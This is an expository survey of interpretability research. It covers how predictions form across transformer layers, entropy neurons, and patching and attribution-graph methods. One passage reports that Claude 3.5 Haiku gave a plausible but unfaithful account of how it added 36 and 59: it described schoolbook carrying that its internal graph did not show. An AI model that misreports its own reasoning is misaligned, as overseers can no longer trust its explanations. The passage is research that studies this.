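In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) followed individual predictions through the layers of four open models. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used the tuned lens to find the top token after each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of these top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions.

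Gupta and colleagues counted how often a layer's top token differed from the model's final choice. Later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top tokens, including nearly all of those that were rare words. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers predict common words and later layers adjust the prediction to fit the context.

The early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. Suppose that "the" is the most common token, at 5% of all text, and that an early state contains no information about what comes next. A lens trained to match the final output does best by giving "the" a probability of 5% every time. As a result, "the" ranks first on every prompt, even though no part of the model has computed that prediction.

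Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias. It gave common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer, but so would the lens in this example. They also trained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates on the most common token, and that token still dominated the early readouts. Its dominance is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the training data. But this result doesn't show whether the early readouts are guesses made by the model or the best guesses someone could make from a state with little information.

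Their patching experiment doesn't depend on the lens. They took the state at the answer position in a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer in a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

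This supports what the lens shows about when the model settles on a set of possible answers, which is usually in the first half of the layers. The model chooses among them later. In the sentiment task, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer, regardless of the model's final answer.

How much the final layers change also depends on the token. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token fact reached the top of the readout at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Earlier tokens can make later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". Words like "the" reached the top at around layer 5, compared with about layer 20 for nouns and verbs. Part of that difference probably comes from the lens itself, because a lens that ranks common words first by default will be right early whenever the answer is a common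 word.

### Three zones in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Jacobian lens can show more of what comes before the prediction because it isn't designed to match the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three zones. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts contain almost nothing meaningful. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they show abstract concepts that persist across many token positions. After that, they show the token the model is about to produce. In the prompt about counting to five and introspecting, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the readouts until the final few layers, where the next token replaced them.

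The Anthropic team based the boundaries on four statistics, after noticing that the J-lens vectors themselves fell into three blocks of similar layers.

| Statistic | First third | Middle zone | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top readouts include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Steep rise |
| How far a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less again |
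| How often the same top token recurs at nearby positions, compared with chance | About chance | Well above chance | Back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors spread across | Small | Large | Larger still |

All four come from the lens, and the team warns that the zones may partly reflect the method. The first third could contain concepts that the J-lens fails to decode, since the R-lens decoded such concepts in the early layers of other models.

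The team tested the first boundary without the lens by replacing a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' input vectors. They varied the proportions and measured how close the state at each layer was to the state for either country alone. In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, although this doesn't show that earlier layers contain no concepts.

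That experiment doesn't test the boundary at 92%. The switch to the next token is partly guaranteed, because the J-lens turns into the model's own output step as it approaches the last layer. How late and how abruptly the switch happens is more informative. But the team notes that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some layers makes them look sharper.

### The turn at the last layer

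Measurements of the state's direction also show a late change, and they need no lens. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, compared the state before and after each layer using cosine similarity:

displacement = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A layer's displacement is 0 if it leaves the state's direction unchanged, 0.5 if it turns the state by 90 degrees, and 1 if it reverses it. In the middle layers of the eight open models tested, most values were below 0.1, but displacement was much larger at or near the end. The size of this jump is the sum of the increases in displacement over the last layers, multiplied by 100. For example, if the second-to-last layer turns the state by 26 degrees and the last one by 60, displacement rises from 0.05 to 0.25, which gives a jump of 20. Over the last three layers, the jumps ranged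 from about 7 to 28.

In Pythia 12B, the last layer's jump grew during training, from 1.1 a fifth of the way through to 10 at the end. The jump also appeared in a model whose developers had trained every layer to predict the next token.

The direction can change a lot in the last layer while the top token stays the same, if the layer removes features that have little effect on the scores. The finding is therefore consistent with the idea that the last layers clear out old content, but also with a late change of answer.

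Shibata and colleagues suspected that the jump meant the middle layers were underused. When they penalised a large turn only at the last layer during training, the turn moved to the layer before. They then penalised turns at every layer, most heavily near the end. Models of three sizes, from 170 million to 3.4 billion parameters, did better on standard tasks with this penalty. A model evidently doesn't need the large late turn that ordinary training tends to produce in order to predict well.

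### Stopping before the last layer

If later layers only confirmed a settled prediction, a model could save time by skipping them. Early exit stops the calculation once an intermediate layer's prediction seems good enough. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested how much it could save in an idealised setting, where each model stopped at a layer whose scores were close enough to the final layer's. A real system couldn't do this, because it would have to run the final layer to make the comparison.

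Even so, the savings were small. On multiple-choice exam questions, while losing at most about five percentage points of accuracy, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, or about one and a half layers per token. Llama3-8B could skip only 0.2%, and Qwen2-7B none. In the newer models, the states stayed quite unlike the final state until near the end of the network. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception to the downward trend and could skip 7.3%.

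These figures are compatible with the finding that models can lose a layer and still predict well. Deleting a middle layer leaves the final layers in place to convert the state into a prediction, while stopping early removes them. Wei and colleagues also applied the model's own output step to the intermediate states, as the logit lens does. A trained correction could make earlier exits possible, so the small savings don't show that the answer was still undecided.

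### Correct answers that lose out late

In some cases, the readouts show a correct answer in the middle of the network and a wrong one at the end. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied this with prompts that give a few labelled examples and ask the model to label a new text. When the example labels were wrong, predictions decoded from intermediate layers were often more accurate than the final ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy with wrong example labels began to diverge from accuracy with right ones at around layer 13 or 14 on nearly every dataset.

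The researchers also tested the effect of removing parts of the model. When the example labels in the prompt were wrong, GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets was 37%. Removing the attention heads after layer 16 raised it to 48%, while removing the later MLP layers instead left it at 38%. The late heads therefore helped produce the wrong labels. But removing late heads slightly lowered accuracy in GPT-NeoX, a larger model. It is also debatable whether producing the wrong labels is a mistake, since a model that copies the pattern in its examples may be following the prompt correctly, even if the labels are false.

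*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a sharper reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. With misleading example labels, accuracy measured with the logit lens fell from about 100% at layer 11 to zero by layer 14. Accuracy on the control prompts also fell, to 49%, so the misleading labels caused only part of the drop. Activation patching pointed to the same region, but the strongest single layer had an effect of only 6.7%.

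A model can miscount the letters in a word even without misleading examples in its prompt. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. But the researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct count from the model's internal state at the word's last token. For most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time.

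They then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to see where the correct count lost probability. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they attribute most of the loss to the last MLP layer, which they say removes about 7.5% of probability from the correct answer. The last layer's attention heads accounted for only 0.2%. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the last layer's attention heads accounted for 9% and its MLP for another 8%.

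These numbers measure the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap can widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one loses none. The researchers selected prompts that the models got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. If the lens gives little probability to any digit before the last layers, the gap can only open there. Some of the failure seems to happen earlier. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the word itself, so the count may not have fully reached that position.

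In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), three models miscounted repeated tokens, and the wrong digit became their top prediction at 85–93% of depth. In two Qwen2.5 models that counted correctly, the right digit emerged at 75% and 87.5% of depth and remained the top prediction. Because right answers can also emerge late, the depth at which a wrong answer appears is weak evidence that something overrode the right one.

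A token's probability can also fall without any component suppressing it. In the toy model, the MLP layer adds 0.6 to Rome's score, but Rome's probability falls from 0.31 to 0.27 because Paris gains more. A similar problem arises in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Qwen3-4B classifies goals as short-term or long-term. The probability of the incorrect answer kept falling through the last eight of the model's 36 layers. Attention outputs mostly raised the correct answer, so the researchers conjectured that late MLP layers were suppressing the incorrect one.

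They tested this by patching each MLP layer's output at the last token position, using 160 pairs of prompts. The main MLP layers mostly raised the correct answer too, though two of them slightly raised the incorrect one for one type of prompt. No single MLP layer accounted for the late drop, which seems to come from many small contributions by both attention and MLP layers. This finding concerns an incorrect answer losing on prompts that the model gets right, so it doesn't refute the letter-counting result. But it shows that a plausible explanation involving a late suppressor can turn out to be wrong when researchers patch the components.

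Many wrong answers also start well before the final layers. In the audio model, hallucinated answers typically appeared at about the same depth as correct answers to other questions, and later layers never changed them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) finds that a correct answer can be decodable partway through a model that still selects another. This result held with three readout methods and a randomised control. The researchers dropped their earlier classification of whole models by type of failure because it relied on a distorted readout.

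### Contrasting early and late layers

*DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", tries to improve answers by using how a prediction changes between layers. It assumes that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, so a token that gains a lot of probability there is more likely to be true. For each new token, the method applies the output step to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each token by

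score = log(final probability / earlier probability)

and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Tokens with a very low final probability are excluded, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would otherwise win.

In the toy model, the starting vector differs most from the final state. Between the two, the probability of Paris rises from 0.11 to 0.72, while that of Rome falls from 0.26 to 0.22. A cut-off at a tenth of the top token's probability removes "the". The contrast then gives Paris 0.89 and Rome 0.11, which strengthens the right answer. If the late layers had raised the probability of a popular misconception instead, the contrast would have strengthened the misconception.

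DoLa's originally reported gains were large, at 12–17 percentage points for LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, and most gained little or nothing. The exceptions were the original Llama and, on TruthfulQA, Pythia. Even for Llama 7B, part of the reported gain came from using the scores without converting them into probabilities. With this corrected, the result on one TruthfulQA measure rose from 0.41 to 0.52, not to the reported 0.64. Qwen 2 72B got worse on all three measures.

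Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the earlier layers, then began rising at the same layer. They suggest this is why comparing the final layer with an earlier one reveals little about which answer is true.

DoLa also has less room to improve models trained to follow instructions. Sun (2026) tested seven DoLa settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. The best scored 60%, compared with 61% for ordinary greedy decoding. The gap is two questions out of 200, and Sun used a reimplementation, so the test shows no benefit from DoLa but no clear harm either.

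*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of a related method on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. None produced a meaningful net gain while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. In Mistral-7B, the method fixed 22 errors but made 16 correct answers wrong when it contrasted the model's output with a middle layer.

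## Neurons that set the model's confidence

The last layers can also change a model's confidence without changing which token is most likely. A few neurons in the final MLP layer mainly do this. Researchers call them entropy neurons, because entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and about 1.58 bits when three tokens are equally likely.

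### A number that the unembedding ignores

Suppose the toy model's residual stream has a third number, which the unembedding multiplies by zero. Its rows for Paris, Rome and "the" are then (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0). In the last layer, an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 10) to the residual stream.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | (7, 1, 0) | (7, 1, 10) |
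| Root mean square | 4.08 | 7.07 |
| Logit for Paris | 3.43 | 1.98 |
| Logit for Rome | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| Logit for "the" | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Probability of Rome | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Probability of "the" | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.91 bits | 1.29 bits |

(Paris gets 0.78 rather than the earlier 0.72 because the root mean square now averages over three numbers instead of two.)

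Every row of the unembedding has a zero in its third position, so the neuron adds nothing to any token's logit. But it makes the state larger, so the final normalisation divides every entry by 7.07 instead of 4.08. This shrinks all three logits by a factor of 1.73, which keeps their order but narrows the gaps between them. Setting the model's temperature, a number that divides all the logits before softmax, to 1.73 has the same effect.

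Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The neuron raises this loss by 0.33 bits if the next token is Paris and lowers it by 1.46 bits if the next token is "the". Training could therefore favour such a neuron, because it raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it more when the model is badly wrong.

### How researchers found them

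Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons in their 2024 study of GPT-2 models while looking at neurons with large output weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them through training is probably useful. In GPT-2 medium, one last-layer neuron had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so the neuron's large weights seemed to have no effect.

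The researchers fixed this neuron's activation at increasingly high values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The divisor in the final normalisation and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token barely changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in almost the opposite direction and makes the model more confident. In the toy model, it would add (0, 0, −10) to the state (7, 1, 10) and return Paris's probability to 0.78.

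Gurnee and colleagues point out that forcing a neuron to high values doesn't show that the model uses it this way. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation even lowered the entropy, possibly because the state already pointed in the direction opposite to the neuron's output. If the state were (7, 1, −10), adding 5 to the third number would shrink it.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on ordinary web text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two changes in loss were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor held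 fixed.

About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect came through the normalisation in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Even the clearest examples in the latter models therefore worked mostly by changing the logits directly, so the toy neuron describes them less well.

### The near-null space of the unembedding

The toy model's third number has a counterpart in real models. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and measures how strongly the unembedding responds to each. GPT-2 small has 768 of these directions, ordered from strongest response to weakest. Stolfo and colleagues found that the response drops almost to zero from around the 755th, and that the six entropy neurons write almost entirely into the directions after that point. The researchers call these directions an effective null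 space, since a true null space would have no effect on the logits.

This space is surprising because the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so it doesn't have to ignore any of its input. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that using dropout during training encourages it. They compared just one pair of small models, two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout. The version with dropout responded much more weakly to roughly the last ten directions.

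Baroni and colleagues tested the neurons' dependence on normalisation in another way, using their version of GPT-2 medium retrained to work with a fixed divisor. Ablating its three main entropy neurons had no effect on the loss. Retraining the model with its normalisation intact also weakened these neurons, so the fixed divisor may not have caused the whole change.

The model with the fixed divisor also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell by about 12%, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. This would be expected if entropy neurons normally lower its confidence, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for these neurons to be the only cause.

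### Holding back on repeated text

Entropy neurons are easiest to observe in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages, each repeated once. In the repeat, the model becomes very confident because of its induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially in the second copy. The researchers capped each neuron at its average activation from the first copy. Capping one neuron lowered the model's entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been keeping the model from becoming much more confident. In natural text containing repeated sequences of six tokens, capping the same neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%.

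To check whether the induction heads drive this neuron, the researchers disabled them by forcing their attention onto the first token of the text. Disabling the most important head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about the particular token it is copying, left the activation at about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to repetition, whatever the text is.

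Another entropy neuron was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, where copying is riskier. For example, in a text that has mentioned "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may introduce someone else.

The main neuron also reduces the loss from confident mistakes in text without repetition. In one example, GPT-2 small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. Across many tokens, capping the neuron's activation slightly lowered the loss where the model was right, but raised it where the model was confidently wrong.

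### Neurons that track how common a token is

A model with little information about the next token can limit its loss by giving each token a probability close to its overall frequency in text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output towards or away from these frequencies, and named them token frequency neurons. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

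Suppose Paris and Rome are equally common tokens, "the" is much more common, and their probabilities are 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04 respectively. A token frequency neuron might raise the logit of "the" by 1 relative to both cities. The probabilities become 0.73, 0.17 and 0.10. Paris is still about 4.3 times as likely as Rome, whereas the entropy neuron reduced this ratio to 2.3. A token frequency neuron can also change the model's top choice if a more common token is close behind.

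The researchers looked for these neurons in Pythia 410M because its training text is public, which let them count how often each token occurs. They ablated neurons both with the logits free to shift along the token-frequency direction and with that shift blocked. For some neurons, much of the effect of ablation depended on the shift. Ablating these neurons changed the distance between the model's output distribution and the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did.

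One of these neurons brings the model's output closer to the token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer from this that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that neurons with an unusually large influence on rare tokens tend to activate together, even though they are scattered across the model.

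### Newer models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found entropy neurons in all five models it tested, which were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. They made up at most 2 in every 1,000 last-layer neurons. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons have smaller output weights than others, so large weights don't reliably identify them.

The same study tested whether entropy neurons can affect the answer itself. The researchers gave each model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" when its entropy neurons were set to their average activations.

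Across the five models, setting the neurons to their average values changed the source of the answer (the prompt, the model's own knowledge or neither) in at most 1% of cases. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, doing so still changed the source more often than doing the same to almost any of 100 random sets of neurons. The evidence for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B was weaker.

Dividing all the logits by the same number can't change their order, so in Llama-3-8B these changes must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. In GPT-2, rescaling alone could change the order, because the model adds a different constant to each token's score after the normalisation. The order is also preserved only when the neurons' values change moderately. When Tighidet and colleagues set Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to about three standard deviations above average, the source of the answer changed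 on 99.5% of prompts.

Entropy neurons might also explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models are well calibrated on question answering (answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time) and that instruction tuning disrupts this. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after this kind of training, with very similar output weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. That conclusion may be too strong, because the paper compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly they activate. Earlier layers could activate the same neurons more strongly in one model than in the other.

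Other parts of a network may also affect the model's confidence. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) tracks calibration through all the layers of several open models, not just the last one.

### What a list of contributions leaves out

Decoding an entropy neuron's output vector into words still produces a ranked list, but the order depends on tiny differences between nearly equal scores. Direct logit attribution, which keeps the divisor fixed, gives the toy neuron a score of exactly zero for every token. Stolfo and colleagues warn that standard analyses could therefore easily miss the mechanism.

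The neuron's effect shows up in the other components' scores instead. The toy model's attention head contributes 0.98 to Paris's lead over Rome without the neuron, but only 0.57 with it, although the head's output is the same in both cases. Every other contribution shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same and nothing in the list points to the cause. To find it, researchers have to remove the neuron and redo the normalisation. (This is the same rescaling that causes part of self-repair.)

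How much the neuron matters depends on what one wants to explain. With greedy decoding, the toy model answers Paris with or without the neuron, so an explanation of that answer can leave it out. With random sampling, the neuron raises the share of runs that answer Rome from 18% to 27%. An explanation of the model's 62% confidence in Paris has to include the neuron.

Some tools use entropy to flag answers that a model may have made up. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) studied this use of entropy in models that answer from documents in the prompt. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. Induction heads helped the models copy correct answers and made them more confident overall, but they also activated the entropy neurons, which offset part of the gain in confidence. A correct answer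 copied from a document can therefore look more doubtful than it should.

To compensate, Kuleshova and colleagues multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. On a set of web search questions, this raised the detection score for Mistral-7B's unsupported answers from 0.67 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. On the conversational questions they had used for the ablations, it scored 0.82 for Mistral-7B, about the same as the 0.83 for average entropy alone. The gain on web questions may have little to do with entropy neurons, because the activity of the induction heads is itself a clue to whether an answer came from the document.

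## Tracing the final score back to earlier layers

Direct logit attribution gives the toy model's attention head the largest share of Paris's lead over Rome, but the head only passed on information from earlier layers. To learn how those layers produced it, researchers can change earlier states and measure how the score changes. They can also build a substitute for the model that is easier to interpret and trace its steps back from the answer.

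### Restoring one state at a time

Causal tracing repeats activation patching at every layer and token position to find where a model holds the information behind an answer. Researchers save the states from a clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restore them one at a time in a corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in". Each time, they record the logit difference between Paris and Rome:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

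Suppose the difference is 1.2 in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raises it to 0.86, this recovers 1.36 of the 1.7 lost, or 80%. Testing every layer and position takes 192 such runs for a 32-layer model and a six-token prompt.

The results show where the information is at each depth. If restoring the state at "Tower" works up to layer 15, and restoring the state at the last position works only from layer 17, attention heads between those layers have probably moved the information to the last position. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, inserting the state at "Tower" after layer 20 into the Colosseum run was enough to make the model answer "Paris".

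This result doesn't show that the model had looked up "Paris" by layer 20, because the patched model would give the same answer if the state had only identified the Eiffel Tower and later layers found the city. Patching the same state into a question about the Colosseum's height would test this. If the model then gave the Eiffel Tower's height, the state must have identified the landmark and not just the city.

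### Patching a single connection

Restoring a component's output changes what every later component reads. Path patching restores it for only one of them, which tests a single connection. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of what earlier components wrote. Suppose an early head writes (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (3, 0) in the clean run, and a later head reads a total of (2, 4) in the corrupted run. Path patching changes the later head's input to (4, 4), while everything else still reads (2, 4). Any change in the answer must then come through the later head.

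Researchers can also patch a head's query, key or value separately. Wang and colleagues did this to show that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act through the name movers' queries.

Testing every connection between components takes a lot of compute because there are so many. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives more than 11,000 pairs in which one component can feed another. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes how researchers often rank the connections first, using an estimate that takes little compute, and then test the most promising ones by patching.

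### Estimating every patch from gradients

The usual estimate is attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference changes when each number in that output changes slightly:

estimated effect = gradient · (clean output − corrupted output)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. In the toy model's Colosseum run, the final state is (3, 5). Raising the first number by 0.01 increases Paris's lead by about 0.0029, and lowering the second by 0.01 increases it by about 0.0017. Restoring the head's clean output raises the first number by 4 and lowers the second by 4, so the estimated effect is 1.8. The true effect is 1.7, and the estimate differs because the final normalisation is nonlinear.

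The error can be much larger if a later neuron switches on. Suppose a neuron outputs nothing until its input exceeds 5, and then outputs the excess. If a patch raises its input from 3 to 9, its output rises from 0 to 4. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two states. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the range and 1 for the rest, so the average is two thirds. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 6 gives the correct answer, 4.

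Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects on sentences like the one about Mary and John, but 42–69% on factual prompts. In GPT-2, one duplicate token head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Direct logit attribution also misses such heads, so a researcher using both methods could easily overlook this one.

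Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, so correcting only for the patched component's own nonlinearity made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the patch is applied. Applying this correction in five small steps reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5% on the name task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual prompts. Gradient estimates are therefore least reliable on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in".

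Relevance patching (RelP) changes how the gradient is calculated. For Pythia models, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) holds the normalisation and the attention weights fixed and treats each neuron's activation function as multiplication by a constant. The R-lens uses similar rules for normalisation and activation functions.

### Attribution graphs

Patching a head or an MLP layer shows that it matters, but these components do many things at once, so the result may say little about what they contributed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separately trained network made of units called features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that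 layer and every later one:

feature activations at layer k: a_k = JumpReLU(E_k h_k)

reconstructed MLP output at layer l: ŷ_l = sum over k ≤ l of D_k→l a_k

Here h_k is the residual stream input to layer k's features, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active at once. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

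In tests on an 18-layer research model, the substitute chose the same top token as the original on only half of the prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. To explain a particular prompt, they therefore fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

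With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. In an attribution graph, each term is an edge, and its strength is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the later feature. Suppose a "basketball" feature gets input from a "Michael Jordan" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5, a "sport" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.2, and an error term that adds 0.1. The edges are 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the total input is 2. Researchers start from the output logit and follow the strongest edges back towards the prompt. Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path that reaches one ends there.

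For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model's graph had two main paths. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of sports in general. The other ran from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". When the researchers suppressed the starting features of either path in the original model, the score for "basketball" changed a lot, while the other path changed much less. Tracing these paths comes closer to showing where the model retrieved the answer than any list of late contributions.

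Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale each node's incoming edges so that their sizes add up to 1, which gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 in the basketball example. If the basketball feature supplies 0.6 of the logit's input, the Michael Jordan feature's influence along this path is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. They sum these products over all paths, keep the most influential nodes and edges, and group similar features by hand.

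### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They found parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

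The features for pairs of endings act like entries in a memorised addition table. The substitute needs this intermediate step because, without it, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two problems add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also respond wrongly to at least one of these.

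Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activations of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The pattern wasn't exact, since reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers also found that almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers. Examining only the final layers would therefore show that the model chose 95, but little about how it combined the approximate size and last digit.

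When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, as taught in school. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, which didn't follow this procedure, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful. During training, the model had learned separately to add and to imitate how people explain addition.

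The model also used the addition-table feature outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped predict that the year would end in 5. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

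### Comparing the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. It uses four tasks: sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The researchers tested four ordinary language models and a small one that they had trained to contain a known circuit.

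Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. It calculates this share like the recovered share in causal tracing, where replacing every connection gives 0 and the full model gives 1. It repeats the test for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and averages the results' distance from 1, so a lower score is better and 0 is perfect.

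| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
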